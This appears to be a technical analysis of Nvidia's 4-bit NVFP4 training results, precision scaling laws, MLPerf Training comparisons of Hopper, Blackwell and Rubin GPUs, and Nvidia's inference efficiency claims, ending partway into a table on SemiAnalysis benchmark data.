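Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token, on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the last 15% of the network, the attention projections and several smaller parts ran in BF16 instead, and one kind of layer ran in 8 bits because too many of its values rounded to zero. In a test on the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, 4-bit training produced about three times as many gradients of exactly zero as BF16, and the number returned to normal when Nvidia switched back to BF16. Nvidia also tried switching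 Super to 8 bits for the later part of training. This improved the loss but not the benchmark scores, so Nvidia kept using 4 bits to the end.

The largest public test is Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them used per token, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion, rather than training a full BF16 model for comparison (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). The gap between the copies and the 4-bit model averaged less than 0.4%. Earlier experiments suggest that such a switch to BF16 recovers most of the lost quality, but the copies had already been trained in 4-bit on trillions of tokens, so this figure would not include any lasting damage.

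Ultra's training diverged twice. The first divergence, near 8 trillion tokens, happened because Nvidia had started accumulating the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to speed up communication. The output layer was not one of the 4-bit layers, and going back to FP32 fixed the problem. Near 16 trillion tokens the loss shot up again, and Nvidia never found out why. A BF16 copy also diverged, so 4-bit rounding is unlikely to have been the immediate cause, but the preceding 16 trillion tokens of 4-bit training could still have contributed. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint, started shrinking the weight updates sooner and cut the run to 20 trillion tokens.

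Outside researchers have found gaps of about the same size in much smaller runs. Dong and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, measured a gap of 0.94% with Nvidia's recipe and cut it to 0.58% by correcting the errors in channels with persistent outliers. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3-type model. The gap with Nvidia's software was 1.34%, or 0.87% with the last four blocks in BF16. Hu's own MXFP4 version was faster but had a gap of 2.11%.

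Short runs like these can mislead. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat, compared recipes over a trillion tokens. Their ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. With every layer in 4 bits, even the study's best recipe diverged on an 8-billion-parameter model, but only after 300 billion tokens. Hu's runs stopped at 160 billion tokens, and those of Dong and colleagues stopped at 60 billion.

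In the table below, the baseline is BF16 except for the 12-billion-parameter model, where it is FP8.

| Model | Tokens | Loss gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 60 billion | 0.94%, or 0.58% with corrections | Dong and colleagues |
| 8 billion, Llama 3 type | 160 billion | 0.87% to 2.11% | Hu |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% | Agrusa and colleagues |
| 30 billion, 3 billion per token | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% | Agrusa and colleagues |
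| Mixture-of-experts, 8 billion per token | 1 trillion | Under 0.6% | *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* |
| 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1%, ending just above 1.5% | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 550 billion, 55 billion per token | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

Nvidia concludes that the gap shrinks as models grow. This would benefit frontier labs, but the large-scale evidence for it consists of one model and the indirect comparison with BF16 copies.

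### What the precision scaling law predicts

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, had predicted a much higher price for 4-bit training. They trained 465 small language models in formats from 3 to 16 bits and found that lower precision hurts a model as if it had fewer parameters. Their starting point was a standard scaling law, which predicts the loss from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

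loss = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Kumar and colleagues replaced *N* with an effective number of parameters, which depends on the number of bits *P*:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because rounding the weights, the activations and the attention values each reduces the model's effective size by a similar factor. Kumar and colleagues also assumed that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its number of bits, so a fixed compute budget allows twice as many parameters in 8 bits as in 16.

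The table below works this out for a hypothetical γ of 4 bits and a fixed number of tokens.

| Bits | Parameters the budget buys | Share that is effective | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | N | 95% | 0.95 N |
| 8 | 2N | 65% | 1.29 N |
| 4 | 4N | 25% | 1.01 N |

Training works best in 8-bit arithmetic because going from 16 bits to 8 lowers quality only slightly, while going from 8 to 4 removes more than half of the model's effective parameters. Kumar and colleagues put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits and warned that below 4 bits a model would have to be over four times as large to make up for the rounding.

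The assumption about cost does not quite fit Rubin, whose rated speed more than quadruples from BF16 to FP8 but only doubles from FP8 to 4 bits. At those speeds, the same budget still gives more effective parameters in FP8 (2.8 N) than in 4 bits (2.2 N).

The NVFP4 runs suggest that the formula overstates the harm from 4-bit training. Kumar and colleagues fitted it to plain integer rounding in the forward pass only, on models of up to 220 million parameters, and checked it on models of up to 1.7 billion. They noticed that floating-point formats did better at 4 bits than the formula predicted, and they expected changes in model design to close much of the gap. The NVFP4 runs used fine-grained scale factors and kept the most sensitive layers in BF16, and the formula accounts for neither.

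They also predicted that the best precision for a model of fixed size rises with the number of training tokens per parameter, and this has held up better. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model was trained on over 800 tokens per parameter and ended with a gap above 1.5%. Ultra was trained on 36, or about 360 counting only the parameters used for each token, and its gap was under 0.4%. Differences in size and method could also explain the smaller gap.

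Later researchers kept the general idea but refined the formula. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) accounts separately for the bits that set a number's range, the bits that set its precision, and the sharing of scale factors. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) keeps the effective number of parameters but uses a different curve to relate it to the weights' precision. Agrusa and colleagues describe a refinement from the Quartet project, in which rounding errors in the forward pass act like a smaller model and bias in the backward pass acts like less training data. This would explain why random rounding of gradients matters so much in long runs.

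### What remains of a 3.5-fold speed gain

If 4-bit training needs 10% more operations to reach the same quality, a lab that switches from FP8 to NVFP4 gains less than the rated speeds suggest. Going from FP8 on the GB200 to NVFP4 on Rubin multiplies the rated speed by 7, but the effective gain is 7 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 6.4. Switching from FP8 to NVFP4 on Rubin itself doubles the rated speed, for an effective gain of about 1.8. Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell compares the two chips in the same format, so a lab that already trains in NVFP4 on Blackwell runs the extra operations on both chips and keeps the full 3.5-fold gain.

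The closest measurement for judging whether 10% is realistic comes from *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at AMD trained a 20-billion-parameter model to a fixed loss. Simulated MXFP4 first needed 20% more steps than BF16, then 5% more once they stopped weights from flickering between neighboring 4-bit values. But they checked the loss only every 768 steps, about a twentieth of the BF16 run, so 5% was the smallest difference they could have recorded. The run also covered only about 2 billion tokens.

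A comparison by Nvidia points to a higher penalty. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and got a loss gap of about 1.5% with NVFP4 and 2.5% with MXFP4. Loss falls so slowly as tokens are added that MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate of roughly 36% per percentage point, a gap of 0.4%, like Ultra's, would require about 13% more tokens, and a gap of 1.5% would require nearly 60% more. The rate comes from one model and would change with the length of the run, but it shows that gaps that look negligible can cancel much of the speed gain. A developer who cares only about benchmark scores might reasonably consider the penalty smaller.

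So far, overhead has reduced the rated speedup more than quality problems have. NVFP4 is rated at four times the speed of BF16 on the GB200 and six times on the GB300. In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model at Nvidia on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and got an overall speedup of about 20%. A speedup of that size would result if only a fifth of the original running time went to work that became six times as fast, and the rest stayed the same.

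Hu's measurements on Blackwell show that memory traffic can cancel the gain from faster 4-bit multiplication, because the GPU also has to find the scale factors, repack the numbers and save copies for the backward pass. BF16 training processed 18,800 tokens per second per GPU. Nvidia's NVFP4 software processed 27,600, about 1.5 times as many, and Hu's fastest version, which merges these steps, processed 37,900, about twice as many. Hu's version with a 2.11% loss gap was almost as fast as the fastest, but it used at most 22% of the chip's rated 4-bit speed.

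Hu's most accurate recipe was 1.44 times as fast as BF16, with a gap of 0.87%. By Nvidia's ratio of extra tokens to gap, making up for that would take about 30% more tokens, so the recipe would be only 1.1 times as fast overall. This probably overstates the extra tokens needed, since they help more in a run as short as Hu's. Even so, 4-bit training on Blackwell gains far less today than the chip's ratings suggest, and better software could recover more of the difference than better rounding could.

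### Formats at frontier labs

Labs disclose little about the formats they train in. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in BF16, as Kumar and colleagues note, and DeepSeek has used FP8 since V3. Epoch AI believes major labs now widely train in 8-bit formats, which is consistent with these examples.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using 4-bit weights in post-training, the stage that follows the main training run. DeepSeek rounds the experts' weights to 4 bits, then converts them back to FP8 to compute. Converting back loses no precision and lets DeepSeek keep its existing FP8 software. When the model generates attempts for reinforcement learning, it uses the 4-bit weights directly, because generating text needs no backward pass. Labs that do a lot of reinforcement learning may therefore benefit from 4-bit speed well before they trust 4-bit gradients.

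*Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* mentions a rumor that OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-120B in 4 bits, but adds that no public documentation exists. The documented 4-bit runs of more than a trillion tokens described here all come from Nvidia, which sells the chips. FP8 ratings are therefore a safer basis than NVFP4 ratings for estimating what frontier labs gain from new hardware.

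## Training speed measured in the MLPerf benchmark

MLPerf Training, the standard public test of AI training hardware, measures how long a complete system takes to train a model. Memory, links between chips and software all affect the time, so the results show how much of its rated speed a chip reaches in practice. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, universities and research labs, publishes a new round of results about twice a year. Vera Rubin first appeared in round 6.1, on November 16, 2026, and trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the same number of Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

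### How the test works

Each test in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* has a fixed model, dataset and quality target, and the score is the time a system takes to reach the target. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters, the target is a loss of 5.6 on a collection of web text. Timing a run to a target, instead of counting operations per second, keeps companies from improving their scores with arithmetic that is fast but too imprecise. If 4-bit rounding makes a model learn more slowly, the model needs more text to reach the target and the run takes longer.

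Training times vary by chance, so companies run each test several times, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. MLCommons estimates that the averages are still off by very roughly 5% for most tests and 2.5% for image tests. The ratio of two results can be off by more than that, so a 1.5-times speedup on one test is hard to tell from a 1.6-times speedup on another.

Companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the results. In the closed division they must train the same model as MLCommons' reference version, but they may rewrite the software. The open division allows a different model. Each entry links to its code, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes the suite as open-source and peer-reviewed. MLCommons sometimes changes or invalidates a result after publication and logs the change.

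The times are therefore measurements that outsiders can check, but they show what a vendor's own engineers can achieve on a system they have tuned for the test. Vendors also choose which tests to enter and with how many GPUs. MLCommons lets them describe their results in short statements, which do not reflect MLCommons' own views, according to its *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026). Nvidia calculated most of the published comparisons between its chip generations from MLCommons' results, and it acknowledges that performance per GPU is not an official MLPerf metric.

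### Hopper to Blackwell

In round 5.0, in June 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave entered a large cluster of GB200 racks together with Nvidia and IBM. CoreWeave found that the cluster trained Llama 3.1 405B at least twice as fast as other entries of similar size. In round 5.1, five months later, 2,560 Blackwell GPUs trained the same model in 18.79 minutes. Nvidia calculates that this was 3 times as fast as its earlier run on the same number of Hopper GPUs, and that the GB300 is more than 4 times as fast as Hopper on this test.

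Much of the improvement between the two rounds came from software. Speed per Blackwell GPU rose by 42%, from about twice that of a Hopper GPU in June to three times in November. The June figure comes from dividing 3 by 1.42, which gives 2.1 and agrees with CoreWeave's earlier result. Nvidia credits the gain to NVFP4 and general software improvements. Round 5.1 was the first with any 4-bit training entries, and Nvidia used NVFP4 for every language model, switching to FP8 for the last few steps to recover accuracy.

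The threefold gain probably overstates what the new hardware contributed, because Nvidia compared new Blackwell runs with older Hopper runs, and some of the general software improvements would presumably have made Hopper faster too. The twofold gain may understate it, since Blackwell's software was still new in June 2025. The speedup from NVFP4 depends on both hardware and software. Hopper has no 4-bit circuits, so no software update could have given it the same speedup.

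The gap is bigger in fine-tuning. One MLPerf test adapts Llama 2 70B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. *MLPerf Training v6.0*, an analysis of the June 2026 results by the investor site What The Chip Happened, calculates that eight GB300 GPUs were 5.4 times as fast on this test as eight H200s. Memory explains part of the difference. According to NVIDIA, the whole model fits on a single GB300 GPU, so the GPUs don't have to split it and exchange results. Frontier models are too big to fit on one GPU, so the Llama 3.1 405B test is a better guide to large training runs.

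### GB200 to GB300

The GB300 is rated faster than the GB200 only in 4-bit arithmetic, where it is 1.5 times as fast. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that in round 6.0, in June 2026, the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. That figure comes from the best test, so the typical gain was smaller, but it is unusual for a chip to exceed its rated gain.

NVIDIA gives two reasons, larger memory and a larger power budget. With 50% more memory, developers can spread a model over fewer GPUs, which then spend less time waiting for each other's results. The extra memory also made it possible to use full-iteration CUDA graphs, a new software technique in which the GPU runs an entire training step without input from the CPU. Rated FLOP/s does not reflect either effect.

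Round 6.0 also introduced a test based on DeepSeek-V3. The fastest run, by CoreWeave, took 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. These were almost certainly GB300 GPUs, as Nvidia's technical post states, although its general MLPerf page names the GB200. CoreWeave quotes a Futurum Research analyst who describes it as a two-minute run on the largest GB300 cluster in the benchmark. On the general page, Nvidia probably confused it with the record run on Llama 3.1 405B, which took 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200 GPUs.

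### Vera Rubin's first results

NVIDIA entered Rubin in all seven tests of round 6.1 and compared it with GB300 entries from the same round, citing the MLCommons entry number for each (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Test | Kind of training | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Pretraining, mixture-of-experts | 1,024 | 2× |
| gpt-oss 20B | Pretraining, mixture-of-experts | 64 | 1.6× |
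| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining, dense | 72 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Fine-tuning, dense | 72 | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation | 128 | 1.4× |

On DeepSeek-V3, Rubin took 4.14 minutes and the GB300 took 8.03, making Rubin 1.94 times as fast. Nvidia's headline uses this result, which comes from the test closest to frontier pretraining. The other tests use fewer GPUs, and most use smaller models. Given MLPerf's noise, the six lower ratios are best read as a single result of about 1.5.

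The new reinforcement learning test had one of the smallest gains. This is a little surprising, because the test includes generating text, which should benefit from Rubin's greater memory bandwidth. Rubin's advantage is much larger in MLPerf's separate inference tests. Time spent coordinating the generating and training phases may have offset some of the benefit of the extra bandwidth.

Rubin recorded the fastest time in six of the seven tests, but this partly reflects the size of the clusters that vendors chose to enter. On DeepSeek-V3, the fastest system was a cluster of 10,240 of Nvidia's older GB300 GPUs, ten times as many as the 1,024 Rubin GPUs it beat. Microsoft Azure ran the test on 10,240 GB200 GPUs.

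Scaling efficiency is the speedup from adding GPUs divided by the factor by which their number grows. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the DeepSeek-V3 time from 16 minutes to about four, an efficiency of about 97%. Blackwell's efficiency was 85% on Llama 3.1 405B, but over a tenfold increase, from 512 to 5,120 GPUs, so the two figures don't show that Rubin scales better.

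Efficiency falls as clusters grow. A GB300 cluster of 8,192 GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes in June, and 1,024 GPUs took 8.03 minutes in November. Eight times as many GPUs were only about four times as fast, an efficiency of about 50%. The comparison is rough because the smaller run used newer software. Larger clusters usually process more text per step, and models then tend to need more text in total to reach the target. Nvidia's published Rubin comparisons stop at 1,024 GPUs, where these problems are still mild.

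### Why the measured gain is smaller than the rated one

Part of the gap between Nvidia's 3.5-fold figure and the round 6.1 result comes from their different baselines. Nvidia's figure compares Rubin with the GB200, while the round 6.1 result compares it with the GB300. Rubin's rated 4-bit speed is 2.3 times that of the GB300, and Rubin achieved most of that gain on DeepSeek-V3.

The table below compares the measured gains with the rated ones. The 2.1 figure is derived from Nvidia's round 5.1 numbers.

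| Step | Test | Measured gain | Rated, BF16 | Rated, FP8 | Rated, fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B, round 5.0 | About 2.1× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 5.1× |
| Hopper to GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B, round 5.1 | 3× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 5.1× |
| Hopper to GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, round 5.1 | Over 4× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 7.5× |
| GB200 to GB300 | Best test, round 6.0 | 1.6× | 1× | 1× | 1.5× |
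| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3, round 6.1 | 1.9× | 1.6× | 3.5× | 2.3× |
| GB300 to Rubin | Other six tests, round 6.1 | 1.4–1.6× | 1.6× | 3.5× | 2.3× |

The simplest explanation for Rubin's results is that part of the training still runs in BF16, where Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB300. Nvidia's NVFP4 method keeps some layers and most of the attention arithmetic in this higher-precision format. The more time a run spends in BF16, the closer its overall speedup is to 1.6.

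NVLink also limits Rubin's speedup. Under its current specifications, Rubin has 1.67 times the GB300's bandwidth between GPUs, or 2 times if the tested racks ran at the 3.6 terabytes per second that NVIDIA still mentions in its account of the results. Either way, bandwidth improved less than 4-bit arithmetic speed did, and this gap matters most for mixture-of-experts models.

Memory bandwidth rose 2.4 times from the GB300 to Rubin, slightly more than the 4-bit rating did, so steps limited by memory bandwidth should speed up about as much as the 4-bit multiplications. Bandwidth does hold Rubin back in 8-bit arithmetic, whose rating rose 3.5 times. Memory size stayed at 288 gigabytes, so Rubin does not benefit, as the GB300 did, from holding more of a model on each GPU.

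The network between racks can't be the main cause of the smaller gains either. Five of the six tests with gains of 1.4 to 1.6 times used 64 or 72 GPUs, which fit in a single rack.

In a hypothetical training run, a GB300 spends 40 of every 100 seconds on 4-bit multiplication, 35 on BF16 arithmetic and exchanges over NVLink, and 25 on work that Rubin does no faster, such as waiting for the CPU or running routines that engineers have not yet tuned. Rubin needs about 17, 22 and 25 seconds for these three parts, or 64 in total. It is therefore 1.56 times as fast overall, even though its 4-bit circuits are 2.3 times as fast.

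The 1.4-fold gains fall below even the 1.6-fold BF16 rating, so some of the training time must go to work that sped up by less than that. Untuned software is a likely cause, since engineers wrote the existing low-level routines for Blackwell's narrower Tensor Cores. After the submission deadline, NVIDIA reran three tests (Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss 20B and DLRMv4) with newer software, and all three ran faster. MLCommons has not verified the reruns.

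Nvidia's comparison of Blackwell with Hopper overstated the newer chip's advantage because it used new software for Blackwell but old results for Hopper. The round 6.1 comparison of Rubin with the GB300 probably understated the newer chip's advantage, because Rubin had just shipped and Nvidia's engineers had been tuning the GB300 for over a year.

Multiplying the GB300's gain of over 4 times on Llama 3.1 405B by Rubin's 1.6 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is also a dense model, gives a rough gain of about 6.5 times over the whole four years. Using Rubin's 1.94 on DeepSeek-V3 instead gives about 8. A Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents, so this standard unit seems to overstate Rubin's current training speed somewhat. The figure of 17.7, which compares the chips in their fastest formats, overstates it much more. Some of the measured gain also comes from software rather than from the chips.

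### Software gains on the same chips

Nvidia's software improved quickly enough to rival a hardware generation. According to NVIDIA, training DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 got 1.27 times as fast in the three months before round 6.0, with no change to the hardware. Speed per GPU rose from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s. Four of the changes came with an estimate of their effect:

- Running the whole training step on the GPU, and merging routines so that data makes fewer trips to memory, added more than 8%. On gpt-oss 20B the same changes added 93%.
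- Overlapping almost all of the traffic between experts with computation, so that GPUs no longer stand idle while data travels, added 8%.
- Faster routines for choosing experts and sending tokens to them added 5%.
- Splitting the model more evenly, so that groups of GPUs responsible for different layers finish at nearly the same time, added 4%.

These estimates multiply to 1.27, the same as the total. But Nvidia also moved the inputs of the attention multiplications from BF16 to an 8-bit format and credits this with a further speedup that it does not quantify, so the estimates probably overlap.

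Moving an operation from BF16 to FP8 doubles its rated speed on a GB300 and more than quadruples it on Rubin, so each conversion widens Rubin's lead over Blackwell. In round 5.1, NVIDIA used 8-bit attention to train Llama 3.1 8B, which made the attention step up to 1.3 times as fast but the whole run only 5% faster. The benefit should be greater on Rubin, though still limited by the share of the run spent on attention.

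Dividing Nvidia's speed figures by each chip's rated speed gives its utilization. A GB300 running at 1,648 teraFLOP/s reaches about 33% of its 8-bit rating, up from 26% three months earlier, and 11% of its 4-bit rating. If Rubin is 1.94 times as fast, it performs about 3,200 teraFLOP/s, or 18% of its 8-bit rating and 9% of its 4-bit rating. Multiplying Rubin's 8-bit rating by Blackwell's utilization would therefore overestimate its delivered compute by a factor of almost two.

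Better software could narrow that gap, as it did for Blackwell, whose speed per GPU rose 42% between two rounds. Rubin's lead over the GB300 is unlikely to grow by the same 42%, however, because the GB300 will keep improving too, and many of the changes, such as overlapping traffic with computation, speed up both chips.

### Google and AMD

Nvidia's lead partly reflects how many companies use its chips. Nvidia says 80% of the closed-division entries in round 6.1 ran on its hardware. In June, What The Chip Happened counted Nvidia hardware in 197 of 227 results, or 87%. Nvidia was also the only chipmaker with results on all seven tests, so each rival was missing from at least one.

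Google is the most important of those rivals, because it trains its own models on its own chips. Google (2026) published ten results in round 6.1, some on Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, and some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Schilling (2026) wrote in a headline on the German site Hardwareluxx that Google is keeping pace as Nvidia scales to 10,240 GPUs. This is plausible for Blackwell, since Ironwood's rated 8-bit speed is only slightly below a GB300's. Nvidia still had the fastest time on every test.

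AMD reports that in round 6.0 its MI355X chip came within 5% of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 on Llama 2 70B fine-tuning and within 6% on Llama 3.1 8B, two of the smaller tests. These gaps are about the size of MLPerf's noise. AMD trained in the MXFP4 number format and Nvidia in NVFP4. The results suggest that AMD's software has improved a lot since earlier independent tests, in which the MI300X fell far short of its rating, although the MI355X is a different chip.

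### Short runs and missing power figures

MLPerf runs are extremely short. In round 6.0, 512 GB300 GPUs finished the Llama 2 70B fine-tuning test in 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds. Hardware failures barely affect such a short run, but they can repeatedly interrupt one that lasts several months. Submitters also prepare their clusters carefully. CoreWeave says it checks that its machines perform consistently, so that slow ones don't hold up the rest, and keeps groups of GPUs that exchange a lot of data in the same rack. The Futurum analyst quoted in CoreWeave's release calls the gap between benchmark performance and production "one of the most persistent challenges" in AI infrastructure.

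The runs also cover only a tiny part of a real training run. The Llama 3.1 8B test starts from random weights and represents an early part of training, according to AMD, which led its design. The targets for Llama 3.1 405B and the older GPT-3 test are both far from the loss of a finished model. The Llama 3.1 405B target of 5.6 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 0.4%, and the GPT-3 target of 2.69 corresponds to about 7%.

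This makes MLPerf a weaker check on 4-bit training in particular. At the speed Nvidia reported in June, 1,024 GB300 GPUs would process about 3 billion tokens in 8.03 minutes. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion, more than 6,000 times as many. The experiments by Agrusa and colleagues showed that the weaknesses of a 4-bit recipe can take far more than 3 billion tokens to appear. A recipe that would fail in a real run could therefore pass an MLPerf test easily, so the benchmark measures the speed of NVFP4 much better than its effect on model quality.

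Companies rarely report the power their systems draw during MLPerf training, although the benchmark has a procedure for measuring it. MLCommons singled out Dell's first training results with power measurements in November 2024 (AIwire, 2024) and did the same for Lenovo in the June 2025 round (MLCommons, 2025), which suggests that such measurements are not routine.

The most important comparison for Rubin, training per watt, remains open because power data is lacking. At its maximum setting of 2,300 watts, a Rubin GPU draws up to 1.64 times as much power as a GB300 GPU at 1,400 watts. If the tested racks ran at that setting, Rubin would do about 1.2 times as much training per watt of chip power as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, but 3% to 15% less on the other six tests. At the 1,800-watt setting, it would do about 1.5 times as much per watt on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1 to 1.2 times as much on the rest.

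## Nvidia's own performance claims and outside tests of inference

Nvidia advertises much larger gains for Rubin than the 1.4 to 2 times it measured in MLPerf Training. Most of these figures are for inference per megawatt, not training per GPU, and each comes from comparing two particular products on a particular model.

| Claimed gain | Products compared | Conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the GPUs | Rubin and GB200 | Training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month | Projection |
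| Up to 10× the tokens per megawatt | Rubin and GB200 | Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, with 32,000 tokens in and 8,000 out | Nvidia's figure, subject to change |
| Up to 30× the tokens per megawatt | Rubin and GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on recorded coding sessions, at 160 tokens per second per user | Nvidia's measurement |
| Up to 50× the tokens per megawatt | GB300 and Hopper | DeepSeek-R1 | SemiAnalysis benchmark data |
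| 1,000,000× the tokens per megawatt | Six generations of Nvidia chips | Inference | Nvidia's figure |

The first two claims are on NVIDIA's product page for the Vera Rubin rack. There, NVIDIA also projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for Rubin racks working alongside racks of another chip, the Groq 3 LPX. The 30-fold claim, from August 2026, is in NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. The last two are in NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*.

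A million-fold gain over six generations requires an average gain of almost 16 times at each of the five steps between them. Rated 8-bit speed per watt of chip power rose by a factor of only 1.5 from the H100 to the GB200 and 1.8 from the GB200 to Rubin. Faster arithmetic therefore accounts for little of the gain in recent steps, and the rest must come from memory, links, software, lower precision and the choice of model and operating conditions.

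### Why Nvidia projects a quarter of the GPUs

A quarter as many Rubin GPUs can finish the same training run in the same month only if each does as much useful work as four GB200 GPUs. Rubin's rated speed per GPU in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic is only 3.5 times that of the GB200. In MLPerf tests, Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 1.94 times as fast as the GB300, which was at most 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, so Rubin's measured speed is at most about 3.1 times the GB200's.

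The deadline helps Rubin close that gap, because efficiency falls as clusters grow. Suppose that doubling the GPUs gives 1.87 times the speed. Then

cluster speed = *s* × *N*^0.9

where *s* is the speed of one GPU and *N* is the number of GPUs. A one-month deadline fixes the cluster speed, so raising *s* by a factor of 3.5 cuts *N* by a factor of 3.5^(1/0.9), which is 4.0. The older chip needs more GPUs because each is slower, and then more again because the bigger cluster wastes more of their time. A lab that kept the same number of GPUs and let the older ones run longer would see only the 3.5-fold difference. With the measured upper limit of 3.1 instead of the rated 3.5, the formula gives 3.5 times fewer GPUs.

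At their maximum settings, one Rubin GPU draws nearly as much power as two GB200 GPUs, so the GPUs in a Rubin cluster with a quarter as many chips would together draw about half as much.

Model size matters because of memory. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. Storing these and the weight itself as 32-bit numbers takes 12 bytes per parameter. One copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model therefore takes 120 terabytes, which requires nine GB200 racks (13.4 terabytes each) or six Rubin racks (20.7 each). DeepSeek-V3 takes only 8 terabytes and fits in either rack, so MLPerf's test with that model doesn't measure performance on models too large for one rack.

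A hypothetical training job shows how memory and links can set the number of GPUs. Each training step must finish in one second and requires 200 petaFLOP of 8-bit arithmetic, 16 terabytes of memory and 100 terabytes of traffic between GPUs. Dividing each requirement by what one GPU offers gives the number of GPUs needed:

| Requirement | GB200 GPUs | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at the full 8-bit rating | 40 | 12 |
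| Memory | 87 | 56 |
| Traffic, if all of it uses NVLink | 56 | 34 |
| Traffic between racks | 112 | None |

Arithmetic is the easiest requirement to meet on both chips. The job needs 87 GB200 GPUs to have enough memory, and since a rack holds only 72, it has to span two racks. If every GPU exchanges data evenly with all the others, half the traffic, 50 terabytes, has to cross the network. Even at Rubin's network speed of 0.45 terabytes per second per GPU, which is faster than the GB200's, that takes 112 GPUs. The 56 Rubin GPUs fit in one rack, so their traffic doesn't have to cross the network.

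Rubin halves the GPU count in this example, although it has only 1.55 times the memory and 1.67 times the NVLink bandwidth. The advantage depends on the job's size. At 24 terabytes, Rubin would need 84 GPUs and so would also need a second rack. Developers can also cut traffic between racks by giving each rack different layers, so how well they divide the model affects the result as much as the hardware does.

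### Tokens per megawatt depend on the speed each user gets

A language model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). Epoch AI modeled both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a GB200 rack. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode. At 4 bits each, the model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, so reading them once per token takes 0.87 milliseconds at the rack's memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second.

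One read of the model's weights can serve many users at once, so larger batches produce more tokens per read. They also slow each user's output, because the rack must do more arithmetic and fetch more stored text at every step. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation, larger batches stop helping at about 870 users per rack with 8,000-token prompts and about 130 with 25,000-token prompts.

Any comparison of tokens per megawatt therefore needs a stated speed per user. Nvidia's marketing comparisons often use fairly high speeds, at which older chips do badly. As the required speed rises, the older chip's batches shrink until it can serve very few users, and the ratio of the newer chip's tokens per megawatt to the older chip's grows without limit.

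Based on ratings alone, the expected gain over the GB200 would be modest, with 1.3 times the memory bandwidth and 1.8 times the 4-bit speed per watt of chip power.

### SemiAnalysis's InferenceX and AgentX

The most detailed outside check on Nvidia's claims is InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs continuously on hundreds of chips (Patel, Quilici and Shan, *InferenceX v2*, 2026). For each system, it plots throughput per megawatt or per dollar against the speed each user gets.

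In July 2026 CoreWeave published inference results for a pre-production Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1, reporting ten times the GB200's throughput per megawatt at about 150 tokens per second per user. Ibarra and colleagues found that the tenfold gain depends on a GB200 baseline from 2025, when Blackwell's software was a year less mature. They compared CoreWeave's data, which they had not verified, with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300. Megawatts here measure the whole site's power, not just the chips'.

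| Tokens per second per user | Rubin over GB300, July 2026 | Rubin over GB200, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
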